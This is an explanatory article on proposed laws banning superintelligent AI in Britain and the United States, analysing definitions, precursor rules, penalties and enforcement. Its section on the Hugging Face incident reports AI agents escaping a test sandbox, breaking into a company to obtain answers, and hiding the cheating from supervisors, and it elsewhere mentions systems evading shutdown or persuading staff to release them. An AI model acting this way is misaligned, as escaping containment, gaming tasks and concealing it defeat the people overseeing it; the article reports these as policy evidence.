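# Prohibiting superintelligent AI in law: definitions, precursors and enforceability

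## What a ban on superintelligent AI has to specify

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including science, programming, planning and persuasion. No developer claims to have built it, but several are trying. Since late 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed making the attempt illegal. Such a law has to describe a system that does not exist yet, clearly enough that a court could tell whether someone was building one.

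Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The industry may be close to AGI or already past it, and opinions differ. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed test, which would be a serious problem in a criminal trial.

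Developers create modern AI systems through training. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and run it on text, images or practice tasks while a program makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Because nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, developers find out what a system can do by testing it during and after training. Training requires compute, the capacity of specialised chips to perform calculations, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly where the American bill's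 restrictions on advanced AI begin.

### The parts of a criminal prohibition

A ban on dealing in heroin has five parts. The statute names the substance and forbids certain conduct, such as supplying it. It also requires a state of mind, roughly that the dealer knew or had reason to suspect what the powder was. The fourth part is a way to decide whether these conditions are met, in practice a laboratory for the chemistry and a jury for the rest. The fifth is the penalty. The first part is easy for heroin because a chemist can identify it in an afternoon.

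Every part of a ban on superintelligence is hard to specify. No equivalent of a chemical test can identify it, so the definition has to name a property that a court can recognise. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, uses a system's ability to overpower the state; the American proposal also uses a comparison with human abilities. The prohibited conduct is hard to define too. ControlAI's proposal covers developing such a system, facilitating its development, deploying it and operating it. But a laboratory trains many models on the way to its best one, and someone has to decide at which point ordinary research became "developing" the banned system.

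A ban must also specify the state of mind required for an offence. Intent means acting with the purpose of bringing about the prohibited result, and a company that trains a larger model to write better software may have no such purpose. Recklessness, taking an unjustified risk of the result, would cover that company, and both bills rely on it. The ban must also specify who decides what it covers. ControlAI's draft has the Home Secretary list the precursors in regulations, while a jury would presumably have to judge whether a given system met the definition. The American sponsors would create a federal department. A representative panel, a group that reflects a population or profession, could also settle the question. The proposed maximum penalties are life imprisonment in Britain and 20 years in prison in the United States.

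### Why the law has to act early

Most criminal law can be enforced after the harm is done. Police investigate a burglary, and the prospect of prison deters other burglars. But if the sponsors are right about superintelligence, there may be no functioning court left to enforce a law that applies only after a catastrophe.

A law triggered by the finished system does only a little better. Under section 17 of ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts a developer must order the forfeiture of the model's weights, including every copy and backup, and normally their destruction. Yet section 3 defines the banned system by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system that meets this definition can therefore defeat the people who would come to switch it off. Evidence is also a problem.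 Prosecutors need not wait for the system to do damage, because the definition covers what it can do, but the most direct way to prove that ability is to test the system after someone has finished building it.

The useful parts of the ban therefore apply to precursors, which are inputs, capabilities or research aims that bring superintelligence closer and that a law can restrict before superintelligence exists. ControlAI's draft includes three kinds of precursor.

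- A precursor resource is a measurable input to AI development. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list compute, and large suppliers would have to report who receives it.
- A precursor skill is an AI capability whose growth indicates that superintelligence is near. The draft names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these.
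- A precursor accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names automated AI research, and intentionally pursuing it would be an offence in its own right.

Rules against precursors have precedent in criminal law, which already punishes attempts and conspiracies and controls explosives and nuclear material before anyone makes a bomb. But early rules also catch more innocent work. For example, a firm that defends hospitals against hackers wants a model that can find holes in the hospitals' systems, which is very close to a precursor skill. Limits on compute are an example of a proxy rule, which restricts something measurable because the real target is hard to measure. Such a rule can miss its target, since a developer with a better training method may reach the same capability on fewer chips.

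### The proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the signatories Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The letter contained no legal test and named no enforcer, but its two conditions matter because they would allow the ban to end. ControlAI's draft contains nothing comparable, and the American sponsors call their ban permanent.

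In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance largely by tracking chips. MIRI wrote the draft for states, which would then have to pass laws restricting their own developers.

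The British bill came out of a longer campaign. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised the question and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, more than 125 UK lawmakers backed the group's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

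The wording has moved a little since the copy of ControlAI's draft that dates from May 2026. In September MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that the group had released its text ahead of Sobel's speech. Both Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) then quoted a definition that refers to a system's "capability" to neutralise the authorities, where the May copy has "capabilities". Nothing turns on that. Larger differences are possible, since the May copy still has the slips of a working draft: section 20 fixes a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), and the offence is actually in section 13(9). (An MP can present a bill of this type with little more than a title; the Commons needs the printed text only by second reading, the first debate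 on a bill's principle.)

That second reading was scheduled for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to get much further. The bill was probably never debated. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a debate led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake as the first of its kind in the chamber. Sobel's bill has time left, since the session began in May 2026 and Mondaq expects no new King's Speech before late 2027. But it lacks government support, and private members' bills very rarely become law without it.

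Ministers withheld that support from the day Sobel presented the bill, when the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Their view of the danger is fairly close to his. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

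Burnham's remedy is a "Manchester compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it: AI that does what people want and lets them step in when it goes wrong, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that the technology serves good ends. None of these is a ban, so on the face of it, a company that could show humans stayed in control would remain free to build superintelligence.

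Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026, before they had released a text. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The text is now public, and the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, points readers to it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed humans, but the later release covers only systems that exceed humans or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new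 cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still there in November, when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the ban on her party's agenda from "day 1". That would require new bills, because unfinished ones lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump could veto any that passed. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the original bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but noted that current employees of leading AI companies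 had endorsed it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Sanders and Casar base much of their case on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way out, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand agents escaped, according to Axios, and they attacked Hugging Face to find answers that would complete their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that it went against what their human supervisors had asked. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office.

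Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts. Anthropic's seem to have begun with a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner about internet access, and Meta's with a misconfigured test. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a system and learn of it late, but much weaker evidence that nobody could control a superintelligent one, since better containment might have stopped them all.

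### The case for and against

The argument for a ban starts from that stronger claim. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, holds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, that slowing its arrival would not reduce the threat, and that a ban need not affect the AI used in medicine, defence and the economy. Sobel adds that each delay in international talks makes loss of control more likely. Opponents answer that a national ban binds only the nation that passes it. The Standard reports that critics of the American bill warn it would weaken US competitiveness, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models. Axios notes that others regard talk of apocalypse as hype that distracts from the harm AI does now. Much of the disagreement depends on whether whoever built superintelligence could control it. If they could, a country that stopped alone would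 give its rivals an enormous advantage. Rivals would gain no such advantage if nobody could control it, but that country would still be exposed to what they built. The sponsors of both bills concede that a lone ban would leave their country exposed, and would require their governments to seek an international prohibition, but neither domestic ban would depend on one.

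## Defining the banned system

Drafters have so far described superintelligence in three ways. Some would ban any system that matches or exceeds humans at enough tasks. Others would ban any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. ControlAI's British draft would ban a system that could defeat the authorities. Some texts mix these approaches, and single words such as "match", "or" and "circumvent" greatly affect what they cover.

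The easiest way to see this is to try each wording on the same four systems:

- a chess engine such as Stockfish, which no human can beat and which cannot do anything else;
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra;
- a criminal's hacking tool, whose owner picks the target and approves each step, while the program finds the way in and keeps rewriting its own code so that the police cannot detect it;
- a hypothetical system that is better than every human expert at everything.

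A sensible ban on superintelligence would cover the hypothetical system but not the chess engine or the hacking tool. Nobody would call the hacking tool superintelligent, and British law already punishes its use, with up to life imprisonment if the attack seriously damages national security. Whether to ban Astra is a political choice, but most people would be surprised if a ban on superintelligence applied to a product already on the market.

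### Comparison with humans

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 contains two tests, and the ban covers a system that meets either one. Under the comparison test, the ban covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities.

The word "match" extends the summary's proposed ban on superintelligence to AGI. A system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks is AGI, and "a broad range" is, if anything, a lower requirement than "most". The ban may also cover Astra, which OpenAI's president thought could qualify as AGI, according to Axios. A court would want better evidence than a company president's opinion of the company's own product, but whether Astra meets the definition would still be disputed at trial. Under the summary,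 a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any system that did.

"Human" is also vague, because the summary does not specify which humans to compare a system with. Astra very probably knows more law and writes better code than the average adult, but the case that it outperforms the best lawyer and the best programmer is much weaker. The words "or tasks" are a problem too, since a prosecutor could pick many tasks from one narrow field. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari video games in a test set. That is arguably a broad range of tasks, but the program caused no alarm.

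The sponsors may have disagreed among themselves or just drafted in a hurry. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes the press release that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders issued on the same day, which described systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they had settled on the higher bar. Their release in the Orlando Advocate describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This wording drops "match" and the separate "tasks", and replaces "a broad range" with "most".

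These changes exclude AGI, as usually defined, from the comparison test. They help less with Astra, because the release does not specify which humans count or how to divide thought into domains. If the comparison is with an average adult, a model that does better in law, medicine, history, programming and most other subjects may already exceed human performance across most domains. The test might not apply until very late in AI development if the comparison is with the leading expert in each field. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly notes that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when gains across enough abilities become unacceptable. They could ask a representative panel. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January and could clarify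 the test then.

There is a serious argument for setting the bar low. If a system that matches human researchers could do AI research, superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, and a law that covered only superintelligence would leave no margin for error. But this is an argument for banning AGI, and legislators who accept it should put AGI in the bill's title and vote on that. A ban that covers AGI only because of one verb in its definition would probably lose the support of everyone who had backed it to stop superintelligence.

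Another way to narrow the comparison is to require more than one property. S. 2938, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and partly by superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket's summary. If a system must have both, the definition excludes a program that only answers questions, however capable it is. But a prosecutor then has more to prove. This matters little in S. 2938, where the definition mostly guides a testing programme. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing it, including nationalisation.

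### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

This phrase makes the comparison test count abilities that a developer has locked away. Without it, the test would be easy to evade, because a company could build a superintelligent model, lock away most of its abilities and point out that the system on sale exhibits nothing unusual. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can often undo that training cheaply. A model can also gain abilities through a short round of further training on specialised examples (fine-tuning), software that lets it browse the internet and run code, or more computing time for each question.

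"Easily" is hard to define. It could refer to money, time or skill, and what is easy changes over time. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that worked through problems in a long chain of written reasoning before it answered. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion described below recalled that about four months later, university researchers could add this kind of reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. A developer could therefore release a lawful model in January and find in May that someone else's discovery had made it illegal. The developer might escape conviction because it lacked a guilty state of mind, but the model would still be banned.

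The US federal assault weapons ban of 1994 used similar wording to cover magazines that someone could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. An expert witness can settle such a question by converting the magazine, which at worst produces one illegal magazine. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to turn it into a superintelligence, which a court should not order. Prosecutors would have to rely on smaller experiments and expert opinion about how much more capable the model could become.

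The release for the introduced bill does not repeat the phrase. If the sponsors dropped it from the bill, they should restore it and add a measure of effort, such as a maximum cost relative to that of the original training run.

### Destroying or disempowering humanity

The summary's other test covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", such as by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. This test depends on what a system could do to humans, regardless of how well it performs against them in an examination.

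"Plan and execute" narrows the definition. A chatbot that can write a detailed plan for a coup does not qualify unless it could also carry the plan out. But "undermining" widens the definition. People accuse one another of undermining the US government every day, and a network of automated accounts that spreads false polling dates arguably does so. The summary treats undermining the government as a way of disempowering humanity, so a prosecutor could argue that a system able to undermine the government meets the whole test. On that reading, the criminal's hacking tool might qualify if it worked on federal agencies. The sponsors' later release is much better because it mentions only overthrowing the federal government. The introduced bill adds the destruction of humanity, according to the Associated Press.

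MIRI's draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is probably the narrowest proposed definition. It excludes a system that could topple every government but leave most people alive, as well as a dangerous system with no superhuman abilities. The definition can be this narrow because inspectors would rarely need it. The agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

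Outcome tests would also require a court to decide whether the system can be controlled. Suppose a company builds the hypothetical system and keeps it in a sealed data centre, where it answers questions from a small staff. Under a comparison test, the seal is irrelevant because the system is still better than everyone at everything. Under an outcome test, the defence would argue that a system with no access to the world cannot "execute" anything, and the prosecution would answer that it could persuade the staff to release it. Nobody today knows how to settle that disagreement, including a jury.

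The term "system" is also ambiguous. Many agents worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face. If one agent could not overthrow a government but ten thousand copies of it together could, a court would have to decide whether the system was the agent, the model behind it or the whole group.

### Power to defeat the authorities

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It does not mention the system's intelligence.

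This definition avoids having to decide which humans to compare the system with. A system that could disable the army is dangerous even if it is bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry. Courts also already deal with national security. The words "because of" exclude some ordinary accidents. Faulty software at a nuclear power station might do terrible damage, but the damage would not result from an ability to defeat the police.

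The hacking tool fits section 3 quite well, though. Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, and a program that rewrites its own code does that. The tool could seriously damage national security if it were used against the electricity grid, because it can "circumvent" the police. "Circumvent" is the weakest verb in the list, but the verbs are joined by "or", so meeting that one is enough. On a plain reading, the tool is an artificial superintelligence system, and whoever intentionally developed it could go to prison for life.

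The draft joins its four authorities with "and", so a defence lawyer would argue that a system must be able to defeat all of them to fall under the ban. The more natural reading is that each is a relevant authority on its own. The drafters could specify either reading in a few words.

The bigger gap is that section 3 does not require the system to act on its own. Section 5 of ControlAI's draft does define independence. A system has a capability independently if people play only a nominal part, merely supply resources or follow the system's directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. But that definition applies only to precursor skills, the abilities that are supposed to warn that superintelligence is near, so the test for those skills is stricter than the test for superintelligence. For example, the hacking tool does not have the precursor skill of attacking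 computer systems, because its owner approves each step, but it may still count as superintelligence.

Few people will object if the ban catches the criminal, but it could also catch a security firm that builds a similar tool to test its clients' defences, or a defence contractor whose drone swarm is good enough to beat an army. A swarm that can neutralise an enemy's armed forces can presumably neutralise Britain's too. A government contract would not protect the contractor, because section 11 applies the prohibition to the Crown.

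It is harder to tell whether Astra qualifies. If a narrow hacking tool does, so does a general model that can do the same work for anyone who asks. OpenAI would reply that its safeguards stop the public version from helping with hacking. Section 3 has no equivalent of "can easily be modified to exhibit", so a court would have to decide whether a system still "can" do what its developer has trained it to refuse.

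Judges might resolve some of these problems with the draft. In *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005), the House of Lords accepted that the ordinary meaning of a defined term can help to interpret an ambiguous definition, and nobody would ordinarily call a burglar's software a superintelligence. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal law defined a chemical weapon so broadly that prosecutors used it against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle. The court refused to read the law that way, partly because no ordinary speaker would call those chemicals a chemical weapon. But Bond's case took years, and a developer deciding what to train next month cannot wait that long for a ruling.

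Adding "independently" to section 3 would exclude the criminal's tool, but it would also exclude some systems that the bill's supporters want to stop. Casar has warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", and a general who used an obedient superhuman system to seize power would be directing it at every step, so the definition would not cover it. It might be better to keep human-directed systems in the definition and require greater damage, such as the loss of the government's ability to function.

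ControlAI has backed a different definition elsewhere. It worked with Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system counts as superintelligence if it can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must have all three abilities, and "autonomously" excludes one that a criminal uses as a tool. "Upend international stability" is far too vague for a jury to apply, but the definition serves a minister's emergency power rather than a crime, so the vagueness does less harm. Oddly, ControlAI has backed a wider definition for a crime punishable by life imprisonment than for a power to shut down data centres.

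The table shows how each wording applies to the four systems. The entries for Astra are the least certain.

| Wording | Chess engine | GPT-6 Astra | Criminal's hacking tool | Better than all experts at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US summary: "match or exceed" humans | No | Arguably | No | Yes |
| US bill as introduced: "exceeds" humans across "most domains" | No | Depends which humans count | No | Yes |
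| US summary: disempowering humanity | No | Probably not | Only if "undermining" the government is enough | Probably, unless sealed off |
| MIRI: superhuman and able to destroy humanity | No | Probably not | No | Probably, unless sealed off |
| ControlAI's bill, section 3 | No | Arguably | Yes | Probably, unless sealed off |
| Kill-switch amendment | No | Probably not | No | Only if it can escape oversight |

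### The pause on "advanced AI development"

The American plan would also pause "advanced AI development", but its summary of 3 September did not define "advanced", and no definition followed for some weeks. The pause could have applied only to the next model from OpenAI or Google, or to every university laboratory with a machine-learning grant. The summary also set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violating "the pauses and prohibitions", so a researcher could have been imprisoned for continuing work that nobody had identified as forbidden.

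The introduced bill instead uses a training-compute threshold. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. S. 2938 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required Congress to approve any alternative definition.

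The compute threshold removes most of the uncertainty because developers can count operations. But it measures the training run, which is only a proxy for danger. It also makes the pause much broader than the ban. Astra may or may not exceed humans across most domains, but as a 2026 frontier model, it almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. OpenAI could presumably keep selling Astra because it has already released it. By The Standard's description, though, OpenAI could not modify it. Unless the bill makes an exception, this safety law would forbid even retraining that makes the model safer, such as teaching it to refuse a newly discovered kind of attack.

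The pause has no fixed end date. It can end only once the new department has staff and rules, so Congress could extend it indefinitely by withholding the department's budget. The definition would still matter after the pause, because companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

### A lawyer's objection

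A corporate lawyer known as Katalina argued in September 2025 that legislators should define the banned system by the capabilities that make catastrophe possible, rather than by its outcome. Her examples were systems that can copy themselves without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically. Her post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was titled *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. In it she criticized proposals to ban AGI that described it, more or less, as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. If extinction identifies the banned system, she wrote, the rule cannot operate until extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.

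She pointed out that other laws already work this way. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has intentionally breached it. A manufacturer in Europe is liable for a defective product however careful it was, and an American company that exports restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. Her main model was nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures: no test explosions of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

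Another LessWrong writer, TsviBT, asked whether fuzzy definitions were a problem, given that courts use them all the time. Katalina answered that society survives when a court mistakes manslaughter for murder, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She added that companies would exploit the fuzziness, much as multinationals avoid tax while staying within the letter of the law. She guessed that multinationals get away with about 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent.

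Her central argument is weaker than it looks. The bills and the MIRI draft all use some version of "could", so a court need not wait for the catastrophe. Her argument does show how difficult proof would be. No safe experiment can demonstrate that a system could destroy humanity, so the prosecution would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking and deception. The trial would then be about precursors anyway, so it would be fairer to list them in the statute.

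The nuclear comparison is also less neat than she suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to account for material, and states may lawfully own far more. The missile figures come from an arrangement on exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but never defines them. The nuclear system therefore combines a ban on something everyone can recognise with exact measurements for inspectors. An AI law could copy the measurements, but it cannot rely on the same recognition, because people do not agree on what superintelligence would look like.

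Both domestic bills drafted so far would make individuals liable to long prison sentences. Katalina had expected a ban to arrive as product safety law, modelled on the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies would treat as a cost of doing business. The prison penalties strengthen her case for precision, because people facing prison have a stronger claim to know in advance what is forbidden. The constitutional rules on vague criminal laws are partly based on the same idea.

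### The replies

One commenter doubted that anyone was proposing outcome definitions, since the bans they had heard of mostly limited training compute or chips. For example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes that no one be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips. Katalina conceded that she had put her claim too broadly and had meant campaigners more than drafters.

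A better objection was that a campaign slogan does not have to be statutory text. Supporters of the 1994 gun law called it a ban on assault weapons, and the statute listed particular models and features. "Ban superintelligence" could work in the same way, with the details left to the bill's drafters. Katalina largely agreed, but thought that campaigners should have an answer ready when a legislator asks what exactly they want to prohibit. This seems right, and ControlAI has since produced an answer in 42 sections, although section 3 still reads a little too much like the slogan.

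Someone else used the same gun law to show that a precise law can still fail. In this commenter's view, much of the ban precisely defined military-looking features that had little to do with gun deaths, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter preferred a long list of forbidden steps towards superintelligence and a rule forbidding any unlisted route, with the United States and China ready to enforce the ban by military force. Katalina thought this approach would make a ban fail. People who had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had told her that successive drafts became weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign. She wrote that company lawyers are then told to find a way round whatever wording survives.

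Another reply was that the law should start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as understanding improves, because nobody knows where the danger begins and waiting for an accurate definition would use up the time left to act. This approach is reasonable for a licensing system, where the regulator can quickly exempt a harmless product, but not for a crime with a 20-year sentence. It also would not justify the phrase "match or exceed" in the American summary.

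Both domestic bills now do some of what Katalina recommended. ControlAI's draft includes precursor skills, and the American bill would ban systems with certain warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement (a system making itself more capable, then using the new ability to do it again). The general definition still covers routes that nobody thought to list.

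A bad backstop definition can still damage the rest of the law. In ControlAI's draft, the definitions of precursor skills and precursor accelerants both refer to ASI systems, so they depend on the definition in section 3. If section 3 covers a hacking tool that a criminal could run today, superintelligence already exists in the legal sense, and the Home Secretary has no sensible way to decide which other skills show that it is near.

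## Letting a representative panel decide

Legislators could also leave superintelligence almost undefined in the law and have a representative panel judge whether a system qualifies. No bill published so far appears to work this way. The British and American bills both define the banned system in words, and the expert board in Sanders and Casar's summary would only advise the new agency. A drafter who wanted a panel to decide might write, "An AI system is an artificial superintelligence from the day on which a panel convened under this Act so determines."

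A representative panel would let lawmakers prohibit superintelligent AI without first agreeing on a definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also notes that the ordinary meaning courts rely on may differ from what experts mean. A panel would get that ordinary meaning directly from people. It could also keep up with the technology better than a numerical threshold in a statute. The US government had to revise its export threshold for "high-performance" computers six times in the 1990s.

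Courts already leave some hard judgements to groups of ordinary people. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of murder, which depends on what the killer intended and believed. Juries decide this even though nobody can observe it directly. However, jurors can draw on their own experience of intending things, while a panel would have no experience of superintelligence to draw on.

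### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

The closest precedent comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so the date AGI arrived could be worth a great deal of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to determine that date. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too loose for a commercial contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. A very popular but unremarkable product might pass that test.

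In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by the company that it had reached AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* that the companies had published no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it.

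The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison inferred that the AGI clause had ended, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) stated that no independent panel remained. OpenAI had announced no AGI for the panel to verify before the arrangement ended. When the company's president suggested in September that Astra might qualify as AGI, there was no longer a panel to verify the claim.

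The panel apparently never sat, so the contract is poor evidence of how well panels judge, but it does show how much depends on who can convene one. Only OpenAI could start the process, and it had a financial reason to do so because a yes from the panel would end the revenue share. A developer facing a criminal ban would have a strong reason not to, so the statute would need to let a regulator refer systems to the panel, or have them referred automatically once they passed some threshold of training compute.

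Two well-informed companies also ended up preferring a date to a vote. A business can plan around 2030 much more easily than around a vote, and developers who could go to prison would presumably prefer a date even more strongly.

### Choosing the members

A panel could represent the public, experts or both. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 2025 open letter made the backing of both a condition for lifting a ban. The choice of members could easily change the verdict. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, whereas policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. A panel of researchers and a panel of civil servants might therefore judge the same system by different criteria.

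Experts can interpret a test result, but many of them work for the developers, own shares in them or campaign against them, so a representative panel of experts would include many people with a stake in the answer. Most members of the public have no such stake, but they would start out knowing very little about the subject.

Drawing members at random is also hard because most people decline. In late 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on cutting emissions, sent 30,000 invitations. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and the organisers picked 110 of them to match the population on traits such as age, education and concern about climate change. People who would give up several weekends to discuss superintelligence are probably more worried or more excited about AI than most people. Making service compulsory, as it is for juries, would reduce this bias.

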